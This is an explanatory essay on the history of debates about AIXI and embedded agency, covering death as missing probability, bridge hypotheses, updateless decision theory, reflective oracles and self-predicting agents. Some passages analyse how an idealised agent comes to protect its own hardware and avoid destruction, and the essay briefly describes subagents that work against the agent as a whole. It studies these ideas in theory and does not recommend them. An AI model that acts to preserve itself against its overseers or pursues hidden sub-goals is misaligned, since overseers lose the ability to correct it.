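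This reply refutes the claim that AIXI cannot represent the consequences of damage, and it weakens Bensinger's argument from simplicity. A program that simulates a robot's surroundings needs a rule for reading percepts off the simulated input wires. If the rule reads a voltage, a crushed wire may give zeros without any special rule for death. AIXI would have reason to avoid those zeros if the designer has coded the lowest reward as a silent signal. Other rules that fit past percepts equally well may return noise, so zeros are plausible but not certain.

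The boundary between agent and world still matters when only the processor is damaged. A commenter who had long defended AIXI on this point eventually traced the boundary to a detail of how a program would simulate the robot. If the program simulates the whole robot and a laser cuts the simulated processor in half, the program still sets the voltage on the robot's output wire from the action AIXI feeds in, as if the processor were working. AIXI can therefore learn to protect its motors, since its actions have no effect without them, but may have no reason to protect the processor. It also has hypotheses in which its actions stop having effects once the processor is damaged, but it would need evidence favouring them before the damage occurred.

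Bensinger thought people avoid such mistakes because they see themselves as one kind of thing among others. They watch other people die and conclude that they can die too. One reader replied that such mistakes would have maimed or killed his children if their parents had not watched over them. In a later discussion, another commenter noted that people who cannot feel pain injure themselves badly and sometimes fatally, which suggests that pain provides much of the protection that Bensinger credited to self-understanding.

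Other machines could provide some of the missing evidence. A reader suggested putting several AIXItls in a room, letting each read the others' inputs, and dropping an anvil on one. The survivors would read garbage from the crushed machine and might infer that anvils would do the same to them. An earlier objection was that a machine receives its twin's destruction as just another input, and its own inputs continue. The suggestion works only if the simplest program that accounts for a machine's own inputs treats that machine like the others, and neither side showed whether it would.

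### Missing probability as death

In 2016 Martin and colleagues found that AIXI's usual definition already allows for death, without a special symbol or an explicit concept of dying. AIXI's hypotheses are semimeasures, which means the probabilities they assign to the possible next percepts can sum to less than 1. If they sum to 0.9 after some action, the missing 0.1 is the probability that no percept will come. An agent that receives no percept takes no further action, and the paper calls this death. It proves that an agent maximizing expected reward behaves exactly as if death were a permanent state with a reward of 0.

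The result applies to a version of AIXI that adds up rewards step by step, so rewards received before death count. In Hutter's one-line formula, a program that stops before the horizon contributes nothing, so the rewards it gave before stopping don't count.

Because death has a fixed value of 0, subtracting a constant from every reward can make the agent choose to die. Suppose it can stay alive for one more step with a reward of 0.5, or die at once. It stays alive, since 0.5 is more than 0. Subtracting 1 from every reward makes staying alive worth −0.5, so the agent chooses death. In ordinary decision problems, such a shift doesn't affect the choice because every option loses the same amount. Here the value of death stays at 0 because no percept arrives to carry a reward. Martin and colleagues prove that AIμ, an agent that knows its true environment from the start, avoids an action that brings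 certain immediate death if rewards are never negative and some other action has positive value. They also prove that if rewards are always negative, AIμ takes such an action whenever one is available.

The paper suggests using this as a tripwire, because an agent with negative rewards would have a reason to destroy itself once it became able to, before it could become a superintelligence. It also concedes that a suicidal agent would itself be dangerous.

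AIXI does not know its environment, and surviving can make it underestimate the danger there. Suppose two worlds send the agent the same percepts, but one kills it with probability 0.1 at every step and the other never does. Each step the agent survives multiplies the weight of the dangerous world, relative to the safe one, by 0.9. After 10 steps the ratio has fallen to about 35% of its starting value, and after 50 steps to about 0.5%. Only the agent's death would be evidence for the dangerous world, and the agent cannot learn from that. Martin and colleagues prove that in any computable environment, if AIXI keeps surviving, its estimate of its chance of dying at the next step, given the actions it actually takes, goes to zero.

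AIXI's beliefs about actions it never takes can persist. For example, if one action is always safe and another is a jump off a cliff, an AIXI that initially expects the jump to kill it, and never jumps for that reason, will keep that expectation. The paper thus refutes the claim that AIXI cannot represent death, but supports Bensinger's suspicion that it may underestimate the risk. The theorems don't guarantee that AIXI will attach the missing probability to a falling anvil in particular, which depends on its prior and on what it has learned about anvils.

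### Despair and mind readers

Christiano thought an approximate AIXI was likely to fail in a way that made self-destruction look mild, by coming to doubt that its decisions had any effect. In *AIXI and Existential Despair* (2011), he imagined one running on a physical computer in an indestructible box. It could model its world as having a special place where its chosen actions enter, or it could model the computer as an ordinary physical object whose outputs follow from the laws of physics. Both models predict perfectly, but Christiano estimated that the purely physical one was about 10,000 bits simpler. The agent would therefore favor that model, and would act erratically on whatever unlikely hypotheses still gave its decisions an effect. Wyeth objected that AIXI receives its actions as free inputs, so copying them is a simpler explanation of what its motors do than computing them from physics.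 Hypotheses in which actions make no difference also add the same amount to the value of every action, so they cancel out. The cancellation alone does not answer Christiano, because the agent would still act on the unlikely hypotheses. Wyeth's point about free inputs is stronger, because it lets ordinary hypotheses in which actions matter keep influencing the agent's choices.

Soares's 2014 case is a simple grid game in which a robot called Rob holds cargo worth $1 and another, Omega, holds cargo worth $100. Omega can read Rob's memory and will trade only if the first eight registers contain a program that will clearly hand over Rob's cargo. A short hand-written program can meet this condition, but AIXItl cannot, however long it trains, because it controls only its output register. In a less artificial version, Omega detects the heat of Rob's computations and refuses to cooperate if Rob runs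 hot, which AIXItl always would because it searches through vast numbers of programs.

Wyeth replied that AIXI has no code to read, since no program computes it, and that such cases almost never arise in practice. Wyeth added that people would usually fail a similar test, such as a doctor demanding a particular brain scan before giving treatment, and suggested letting an approximation of AIXI choose some of its own computations as actions. Soares had already argued that a human failing is no reason to accept the same failing in an ideal agent. Soares also noted that an AIXItl whose outputs could rewrite its code would no longer be AIXItl, so the theorems about AIXItl would not cover it. The case does show that an AIXItl inside the world can lose to a much smaller program, even if few real situations resemble it.

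### Versions of AIXI without the clean separation

The most direct way to weaken the boundary is to let AIXI predict its actions and percepts as one sequence. Wyeth and Hutter call this agent joint AIXI, and note that people had usually assumed, without proof, that it would fail. They tested it on an environment in which each percept copies the action before it. For some infinite sequence of actions, the probability joint AIXI's prior assigns to the whole run of correct percepts shrinks to zero, although a person would spot the rule at once. No program can compute such a sequence, and joint AIXI might never choose it, so the result does not show that the agent behaves badly.

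If the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1, the prior learns to predict any deterministic computable environment, whatever actions the agent takes. Whether this extends to environments with randomness is an open question. Rescaling also removes the shortfall in probability that Martin and colleagues interpret as death, so an agent using the rescaled prior would need another way to represent death.

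Wyeth's other proposal keeps the free inputs and changes what AIXI remembers. In conversations with Wyeth, Hutter had always insisted that AIXI would not drop an anvil on its head, since people long believed their souls were separate from their bodies and mostly managed well enough. They eventually found that they had different ideas of what AIXI does after an action it would not have chosen. AIXI's basic definition does not cover this case, because an AIXI that always works correctly never takes such an action.

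Suppose AIXI computes "left", but an electrode in its chip changes the action to "right". The usual extension of AIXI records "right" as its action and sees its arm move right, so it detects no mismatch. It accepts past actions it would not have chosen, like someone who takes over a game from a friend who has been playing badly. The specialist's reply assumed that AIXI remembers the action it chose, which may be false if the tampering also affects that memory. Wyeth's off-policy AIXI ignores that memory and uses its stored percepts to recompute what it would have done at each earlier step. Here it gets "left", and the mismatch with the arm it saw moving right is evidence of interference.

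Let μ be an environment, f a rule that turns each chosen action into the one actually carried out, and μ_f the environment with f built in. Wyeth proved that off-policy AIXI acting in μ while f corrupts its actions receives each sequence of percepts with the same probability as an uncorrupted AIXI acting in μ_f, and so earns the same expected reward. If f is computable, μ_f is one of AIXI's ordinary hypotheses, so the agent can learn about the tampering as it learns about anything else.

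Wyeth extends the argument from electrodes to anvils informally. He imagines engineers showing AIXI the outside world and harmlessly interfering with its chip before giving it powerful motors. Programs that describe the interference using the same physics as everything else would gain weight. They would predict that crushing the chip corrupts every later action and perhaps leaves the reward at 0 forever. AIXI would then have a strong reason to leave the anvil alone, even though it still could not believe that its choices depend on the chip.

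The theorem assumes that AIXI's stored percepts and recomputation stay intact, and an anvil would destroy both. Also, a physical machine could only approximate AIXI. With more computing power, it might recompute its past actions, find better ones, and mistake its earlier errors for tampering. Wyeth thought this might lead some approximations to seek more computing power, but could not prove it.

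## Naturalized induction and the turn to embedded agency

Even off-policy AIXI, which can learn that something is tampering with its actions, considers only programs that exchange actions and percepts with an agent outside them. Yudkowsky and Bensinger wanted a different kind of hypothesis and called the search for one naturalized induction. On the LessWrong wiki, Bensinger (2014) defined it as the open problem of building an algorithm that predicts accurately from data and treats itself, its data and its hypotheses as parts of the physical world it models. Yudkowsky first posted his thoughts on the problem on Facebook and answered questions there for several hours. Bensinger turned them into five posts between December 2013 and March 2014, which LessWrong now hosts as the sequence *Naturalized Induction* (Bensinger 2020).

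### Bridge hypotheses

The first post, Bensinger's *Building Phenomenological Bridges* (2013), introduces an imaginary agent called Cai, which experiences colors four at a time, such as cyan, yellow, yellow, magenta. After four of these sets, it has to predict the next. Cai believes that it is the central tile in a three-by-three grid of white, black and gray tiles, which change according to fixed local laws. It takes each set of colors to be its view of the tiles to the south, west, north and east, in that order. The tiles themselves have no colors, so Cai needs a rule that links their shades to the colors it experiences.

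Bensinger gives two hypotheses that fit all the data. Under Hypothesis A, the linking rule is simple but the laws of the grid are complicated. Black tiles look cyan, white ones yellow and gray ones magenta. Neighboring gray and white tiles swap shades, except that a white tile between a white one and a gray one turns black. A black tile between two white ones turns white, unless it touches a third white tile. Under Hypothesis B, neighboring gray and white tiles swap shades and nothing else changes, but the linking rule makes an exception for a gray tile to the north, which looks cyan. The cyan to the north in the third set of colors is therefore a black tile under A and a gray one under B. The two hypotheses also predict different colors later.

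Bensinger calls such a linking rule a bridge hypothesis if the agent gives it a probability and revises it as evidence comes in. An agent has to balance the simplicity of its bridges against the simplicity of its physics. If complicated bridges carry no penalty, the agent could believe that the universe is a single apricot, with a separate bridge from each atom to some complex experience. If only the simplest bridges are allowed, it will conclude that the world consists of objects shaped just like its own experiences.

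Bridges can also connect an agent to its own hardware. An AI that examined its transistors under a microscope would find positive and negative voltages, but would still have to work out which of them it experiences as a 1. Suppose Cai wants as many gray tiles as possible and has linked its perception to one tile of its body. Cai then has a reason to protect that tile, even if nobody programmed it to, because losing the tile would leave it with worse information for choosing later actions.

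According to *The Problem with AIXI*, AIXI has a bridge axiom, a fixed rule that equates its experiences with the environment program's outputs. For AIXI, experiencing a 3 is the same thing as the program printing a 3. AIXI can be uncertain about which program is running, but not about this rule.

A LessWrong commenter thought that AIXI already had bridges. In the commenter's view, the bridge is the rule that a program simulating the world uses to extract AIXI's percepts from the simulation. AIXI considers many such rules and drops those that predict badly, as a learner with bridge hypotheses would. Yudkowsky accepted this analysis, except for the commenter's closing remark that AIXI's behaviour eerily resembles human behaviour.

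Bensinger therefore overstated the contrast between a fixed axiom and revisable bridge hypotheses. AIXI can revise its beliefs about which physical events produce its percepts, but it has no such beliefs about which ones produce its choices, because every program it considers takes its actions as input.

### The simplest world instead of the simplest program

Bensinger proposed a naturalized inductor that would look for the simplest lawful universe in which its data are likely to arise somewhere, rather than the simplest program that would print the data, as a Solomonoff inductor does. The agent's sensors and processor would be objects in that universe, under the same laws as everything else. A hypothesis of this kind could predict that crushing the processor ends the agent's experience, without needing a special rule for endings.

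Xia, the fictional defender of AIXI in Bensinger's dialogue, calls the proposal for a prior built from simple universes and simple bridges "a bumper sticker, not an algorithm". Nobody had shown that such a prior would give better results, and the proposal's informality might conceal flaws. Bensinger called the worry completely reasonable but denied that it made AIXI any less flawed. Xia answers that a flaw nobody can avoid is not much of a flaw. Bensinger expected something better because humans do not drop anvils on their own heads. That shows that some physical reasoners avoid the mistake, but it gives no evidence that they do so with bridge hypotheses.

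Bensinger also had doubts about bridge hypotheses, which he called extremely awkward in *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?* (Bensinger, 2014). A designer who permanently separates them from physical hypotheses might penalize complexity wrongly in one of the two groups, and a framework that suits one kind of brain might fail when the agent extends its visual system onto new hardware. He still did not see how to remove them, because an agent needs something that brings in new information and something that the information changes, and it has to relate the two. The only framework he knew of that might manage without bridge hypotheses was Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT), which he said he did not understand well enough to judge.

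### The dispute over updateless decision theory

A UDT agent considers every possible rule for mapping inputs to outputs, works out what would follow in each possible world if its algorithm implemented that rule, and adopts the best one. It does not revise its beliefs as observations arrive. In March 2014 Dai asked, in the comments on Bensinger's fourth post, whether Bensinger was spending a lot of time on a problem that UDT had already solved.

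Dai's argument starts from the fact that mathematical truths have physical consequences. For example, Fermat's Last Theorem implies that no computer searching for a counterexample will ever find one. An algorithm's output on a given input is also a mathematical fact, so an agent can ask what would happen in the universes it cares about if its own algorithm gave a certain output. The agent may be unsure whether some machine embodies that algorithm. But people can be equally unsure whether some machine is searching for counterexamples to Fermat's theorem, and any general intelligence has to handle that sort of uncertainty. Dai concluded that agents need no special bridges for their experiences.

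Another participant described how such an agent would treat its own hardware. It would search each model of the universe for structures that depend logically on its output. Destroying its computer would leave fewer of these structures and so reduce its influence over later events, while building a faster copy would increase it.

Yudkowsky replied that UDT might reduce one aspect of the problem to another unsolved problem. It did not supply a prior over universes or explain how to recognize computations equivalent to the agent's own inside them, how an agent made of parts should modify itself, or how an agent could reason about large objects without simulating every atom. Yudkowsky's equation for UDT chose among maps from sensory sequences to actions, and he asked what would happen to such a map when the agent acquired a new sensor. He found it more natural to let an AI treat any event in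 its memory as an observation. Dai thought a preprocessor could encode whatever the sensors produced, and saw no need to abandon a fixed sensory boundary.

They also disagreed about what counts as a solution. Dai thought it was enough to reduce a problem to one that researchers must solve anyway. Bensinger answered that merging two problems is progress only if the merged problem is easier or more illuminating. Dai agreed that the prior over universes was unsolved, and hoped that a good theory of logical uncertainty (uncertainty about mathematical facts one has not yet worked out) would settle several of the other points. Yudkowsky compared this to expecting the one true prior to follow from probability theory. He seems to have been right about that, because rules for handling uncertainty do not determine which hypotheses to start with. But Dai's argument does show that bridges need not be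 a separate kind of belief.

Vanessa Kosoy, another participant, proposed a formal measure called the updateless intelligence metric. It puts a Solomonoff prior on sequences of bits that describe the universe, instead of on sequences of percepts. It scores programs written for an abstract robot and accounts for limits on computing power. It treats input channels much like other events in the robot's memory, which is relevant to Yudkowsky's question about new sensors. Kosoy could not write down the best program of a given length, so the metric defined a target without a method for reaching it.

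She and Alex Appel later developed a much larger theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, which she presented in 2021 as a formal theory of naturalized induction. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, a 2022 interview on the alignment research podcast AXRP, she described the underlying framework as a way to analyze learning when the true environment may not be among the learner's hypotheses. The physicalist version also defines what it means for a universe to run a program. This definition fails with ordinary probabilities, because nearly every program then counts as running in every universe. The theory therefore assigns no definite probability to some matters, including the agent's own future behaviour.

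### Formal models of an agent inside its world

Other researchers tried to model the agent mathematically as part of its environment. Orseau and Ring went furthest in 2012, two years before the UDT exchange. In their model of space-time embedded intelligence, the designers choose a string of at most l bits and place it in the environment, which does all the computing. The environment may run the string, change it or erase it. The best agent is the string with the highest expected utility, given the designers' utility function and their beliefs about the environment. Because the model has no boundary between agent and environment, death, self-modification and running out of time are ordinary events.

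The model is this general because it assumes very little about the agent. Wyeth and Hutter grant that it seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but for that reason they doubt that it is a useful theory of intelligence. Wyeth has added that once the environment can do anything with the string, the designers may just be building a tool for a particular task. If the task is keeping a room warm, the best string might be a thermostat's program. AIXI's equation describes how an agent learns and plans, whereas Orseau and Ring's definition leaves the designers to find a string that does so.

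Nate Soares's *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (2015) continued Bensinger's sequence in technical form. The first problem is induction for an agent that must infer, from its sensory data, a universe that contains and computes it. The second is interaction, in which the agent must also learn to achieve complex goals in that universe. Soares modeled these on the corresponding problems of Solomonoff and Hutter, which clearly specify what the agent faces and what counts as success. If the universe computes the predictor, a definition must also specify which universes to consider, where in them the data arise and how to judge a predictor that the universe has altered. The paper makes these gaps precise but does not fill them, so it achieves less than the other formal work, though it also assumes less.

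A third group of papers addressed a narrower problem. AIXI is not among its own hypotheses, so it cannot model a world that contains another AIXI. Benja Fallenstein, Soares and Jessica Taylor, all then at MIRI, removed this limit in 2015 with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that may themselves consult it. Each question is whether a given program outputs 1 with probability greater than a given p.

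Reflective oracles that behave consistently for all programs at once can be proved to exist. They avoid contradiction because they may answer at random when the true probability is exactly p, the threshold in the question. Consider a program that asks the oracle whether its own output will be 1 with probability greater than one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always output 0, and if it always answered no, the program would always output 1, so the oracle would be wrong either way. A reflective oracle instead answers yes half the time. The program then outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, which is the case in which random answers are allowed.

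Reflective AIXI's hypotheses are programs with access to a reflective oracle. It can compute its own choices with the same oracle, so it belongs to the class of things it can model. Two reflective AIXIs can each assign positive probability to the other's actual behaviour.

Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein used the same device in 2016 to solve the grain of truth problem in game theory. A player has a grain of truth if its prior gives some weight to the policies the other players follow. If each player's prior covers all computable policies, the best response to that prior is generally uncomputable, so players who respond optimally are outside each other's priors. Adding their policies to the class creates new best responses that may also lie outside it. Earlier work had found only small classes that avoid this regress. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein constructed a class that contains every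 computable policy and the best responses to priors over the class itself.

Agents that don't know their environment may still never come to act optimally, even though each has a grain of truth, for the same reason that AIXI can stay with a poor action under a dogmatic prior. Leike and his co-authors proved a better result for Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities, acts on it for a while, and then picks again. These agents approach a state in which none could gain more than a small amount by changing only its own policy.

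The 2016 paper also describes a reflective oracle that a computer can approximate, with guesses that eventually settle. Wyeth and Hutter consider this a better computability result than any shown for AIXI itself, and call reflective AIXI "perhaps underappreciated". They see its main limitation as its continued assumption of unlimited computation, which leaves it unclear how the agent would treat improvements to itself. The oracle solves an agent's problem of modeling other agents as powerful as itself, but Bensinger had also wanted a theory of how changes to an agent's hardware change its thinking.

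### Embedded agency

In 2018 Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, two MIRI researchers, brought these concerns together in *Embedded Agency*, which links back to Bensinger's first post on bridges. An embedded agent is part of its environment, smaller than it, and made of the same kind of stuff. It has no fixed input and output channels, and it can reason about and change itself. Demski and Garrabrant used AIXI as their main example of an agent that is not embedded.

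"Embedded Agency" divides the subject into four areas. *Embedded world-models* covers most of what Bensinger had called naturalized induction, including how an agent can learn about a world too large for it to model in full. *Decision theory* covers what it means for an agent to consider an action it will not take. *Robust delegation* concerns an agent that builds or becomes a more capable successor and wants that successor to keep the original agent's goals. *Subsystem alignment* concerns parts of an agent that may work against the whole, such as a search process that produces another optimizer with its own aims.

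The last two areas go well beyond the debate about AIXI. In 2014, Yudkowsky had listed self-modification only as one of the things UDT left open. Demski and Garrabrant treated both self-modification and the possibility of conflict inside an agent as consequences of the fact that an agent is made of parts, which also makes learning difficult.

They also showed that AIXI's boundary lets it avoid a problem in reasoning about its own actions. Suppose an agent that knows its own program has to choose between a $5 bill and a $10 bill by proving what would follow from each choice. If it proves that taking the $10 would get it nothing, it takes the $5. The statement it proved is then true, because in logic an "if" statement with a false first half is always true. Löb's theorem implies that an agent of this kind can find such a proof. AIXI's actions are free inputs, so it can feed each one into its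 environment programs and compare the results. A theory that removes the boundary needs another way to define what would happen if the agent acted differently.

*Embedded Agency* explained why problems that researchers had been studying separately might share a cause. It did not offer a replacement for AIXI or solve naturalized induction. The problems may not share a solution, and Bensinger's reply to Dai, that combining problems helps only if the combination is easier to work on, applies here too.

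### Agents that predict themselves

A more modest approach keeps most of AIXI but has the agent predict its own actions, as joint AIXI does, which changes how it decides. Suppose the agent plays one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma and considers it equally likely that both players cooperate or that both defect. Each player gets 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Ordinary AIXI doesn't treat its own move as evidence about which hypothesis is true, so it expects 1.5 from cooperating and 3 from defecting, and it defects. For joint AIXI, cooperating rules out the hypothesis that both defect, and defecting rules out the hypothesis that both cooperate. It therefore expects 3 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates.

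Treating actions as evidence also exposes joint AIXI to a new kind of error, since a strange run of actions can shift weight toward hypotheses that predict percepts badly. It can fail this way in the environment where percepts copy actions. Wyeth and Hutter let an adversary choose the actions there because joint AIXI does not draw its own actions from its beliefs, and they had no useful guarantee about what it would choose. Rescaling the probabilities removes the error in deterministic environments, but predicting correctly does not by itself make the agent act well. Wyeth and Hutter call its way of choosing somewhat short-sighted because it ignores the later actions it intends to perform.

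Researchers turned to reflective AIXI because they presumed that joint AIXI fails. A related design from 2023, Self-AIXI, is uncertain about both its own policy and its environment, and plans only one step ahead. However, it treats its policy and environment as independent, so its actions give it no evidence about other agents.

In November 2025, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, a team mostly at Google that included Hutter, combined these ideas in a theory of many interacting agents. Their paper, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, replaces environments with universes, each of which includes the agent itself, its way of learning and any other agents. It uses reflective oracles to guarantee that the true universe is among the hypotheses, and it gives simpler universes more weight. This weighting favors universes in which agents resemble each other. If one agent takes 1,000 bits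 to describe, two unrelated agents take about 2,000, but two copies take only slightly more than 1,000.

An agent with this prior treats its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will choose. It can therefore cooperate with an exact copy of itself, as Yudkowsky's 2003 challenge required and AIXItl could not. Meulemans and colleagues prove that such agents' policies approach nearly the best responses to their own beliefs, including beliefs about how their choices correlate with those of others. Those beliefs can still be wrong about moves that nobody makes. The theory also relies on evidential decision theory, which recommends the action one would be happiest to learn one had taken. Many philosophers instead hold that only an action's causal effects should count, and on that view the agent should still defect against its copy.

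Wyeth first presented his survey of the objections to AIXI as a rebuttal of almost all of them. He later called this a drastic overstatement, and now thinks that many of the criticisms are roughly correct but not formal enough. He accepts that AIXI assumes a separation from the world that no real machine has, and that the original model does not cover self-improving AI. But he complains that critics mostly abandoned the theory when they found its limits, whereas researchers in computational complexity routinely study their obstacles until they can prove theorems about them. He expects that a small change to AIXI will overcome or at least patch the problems of embeddedness.

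Nobody has yet produced such a change. The history of joint AIXI does support his complaint about informality, because researchers moved on to reflective AIXI in 2015 without proving that the simpler agent fails.
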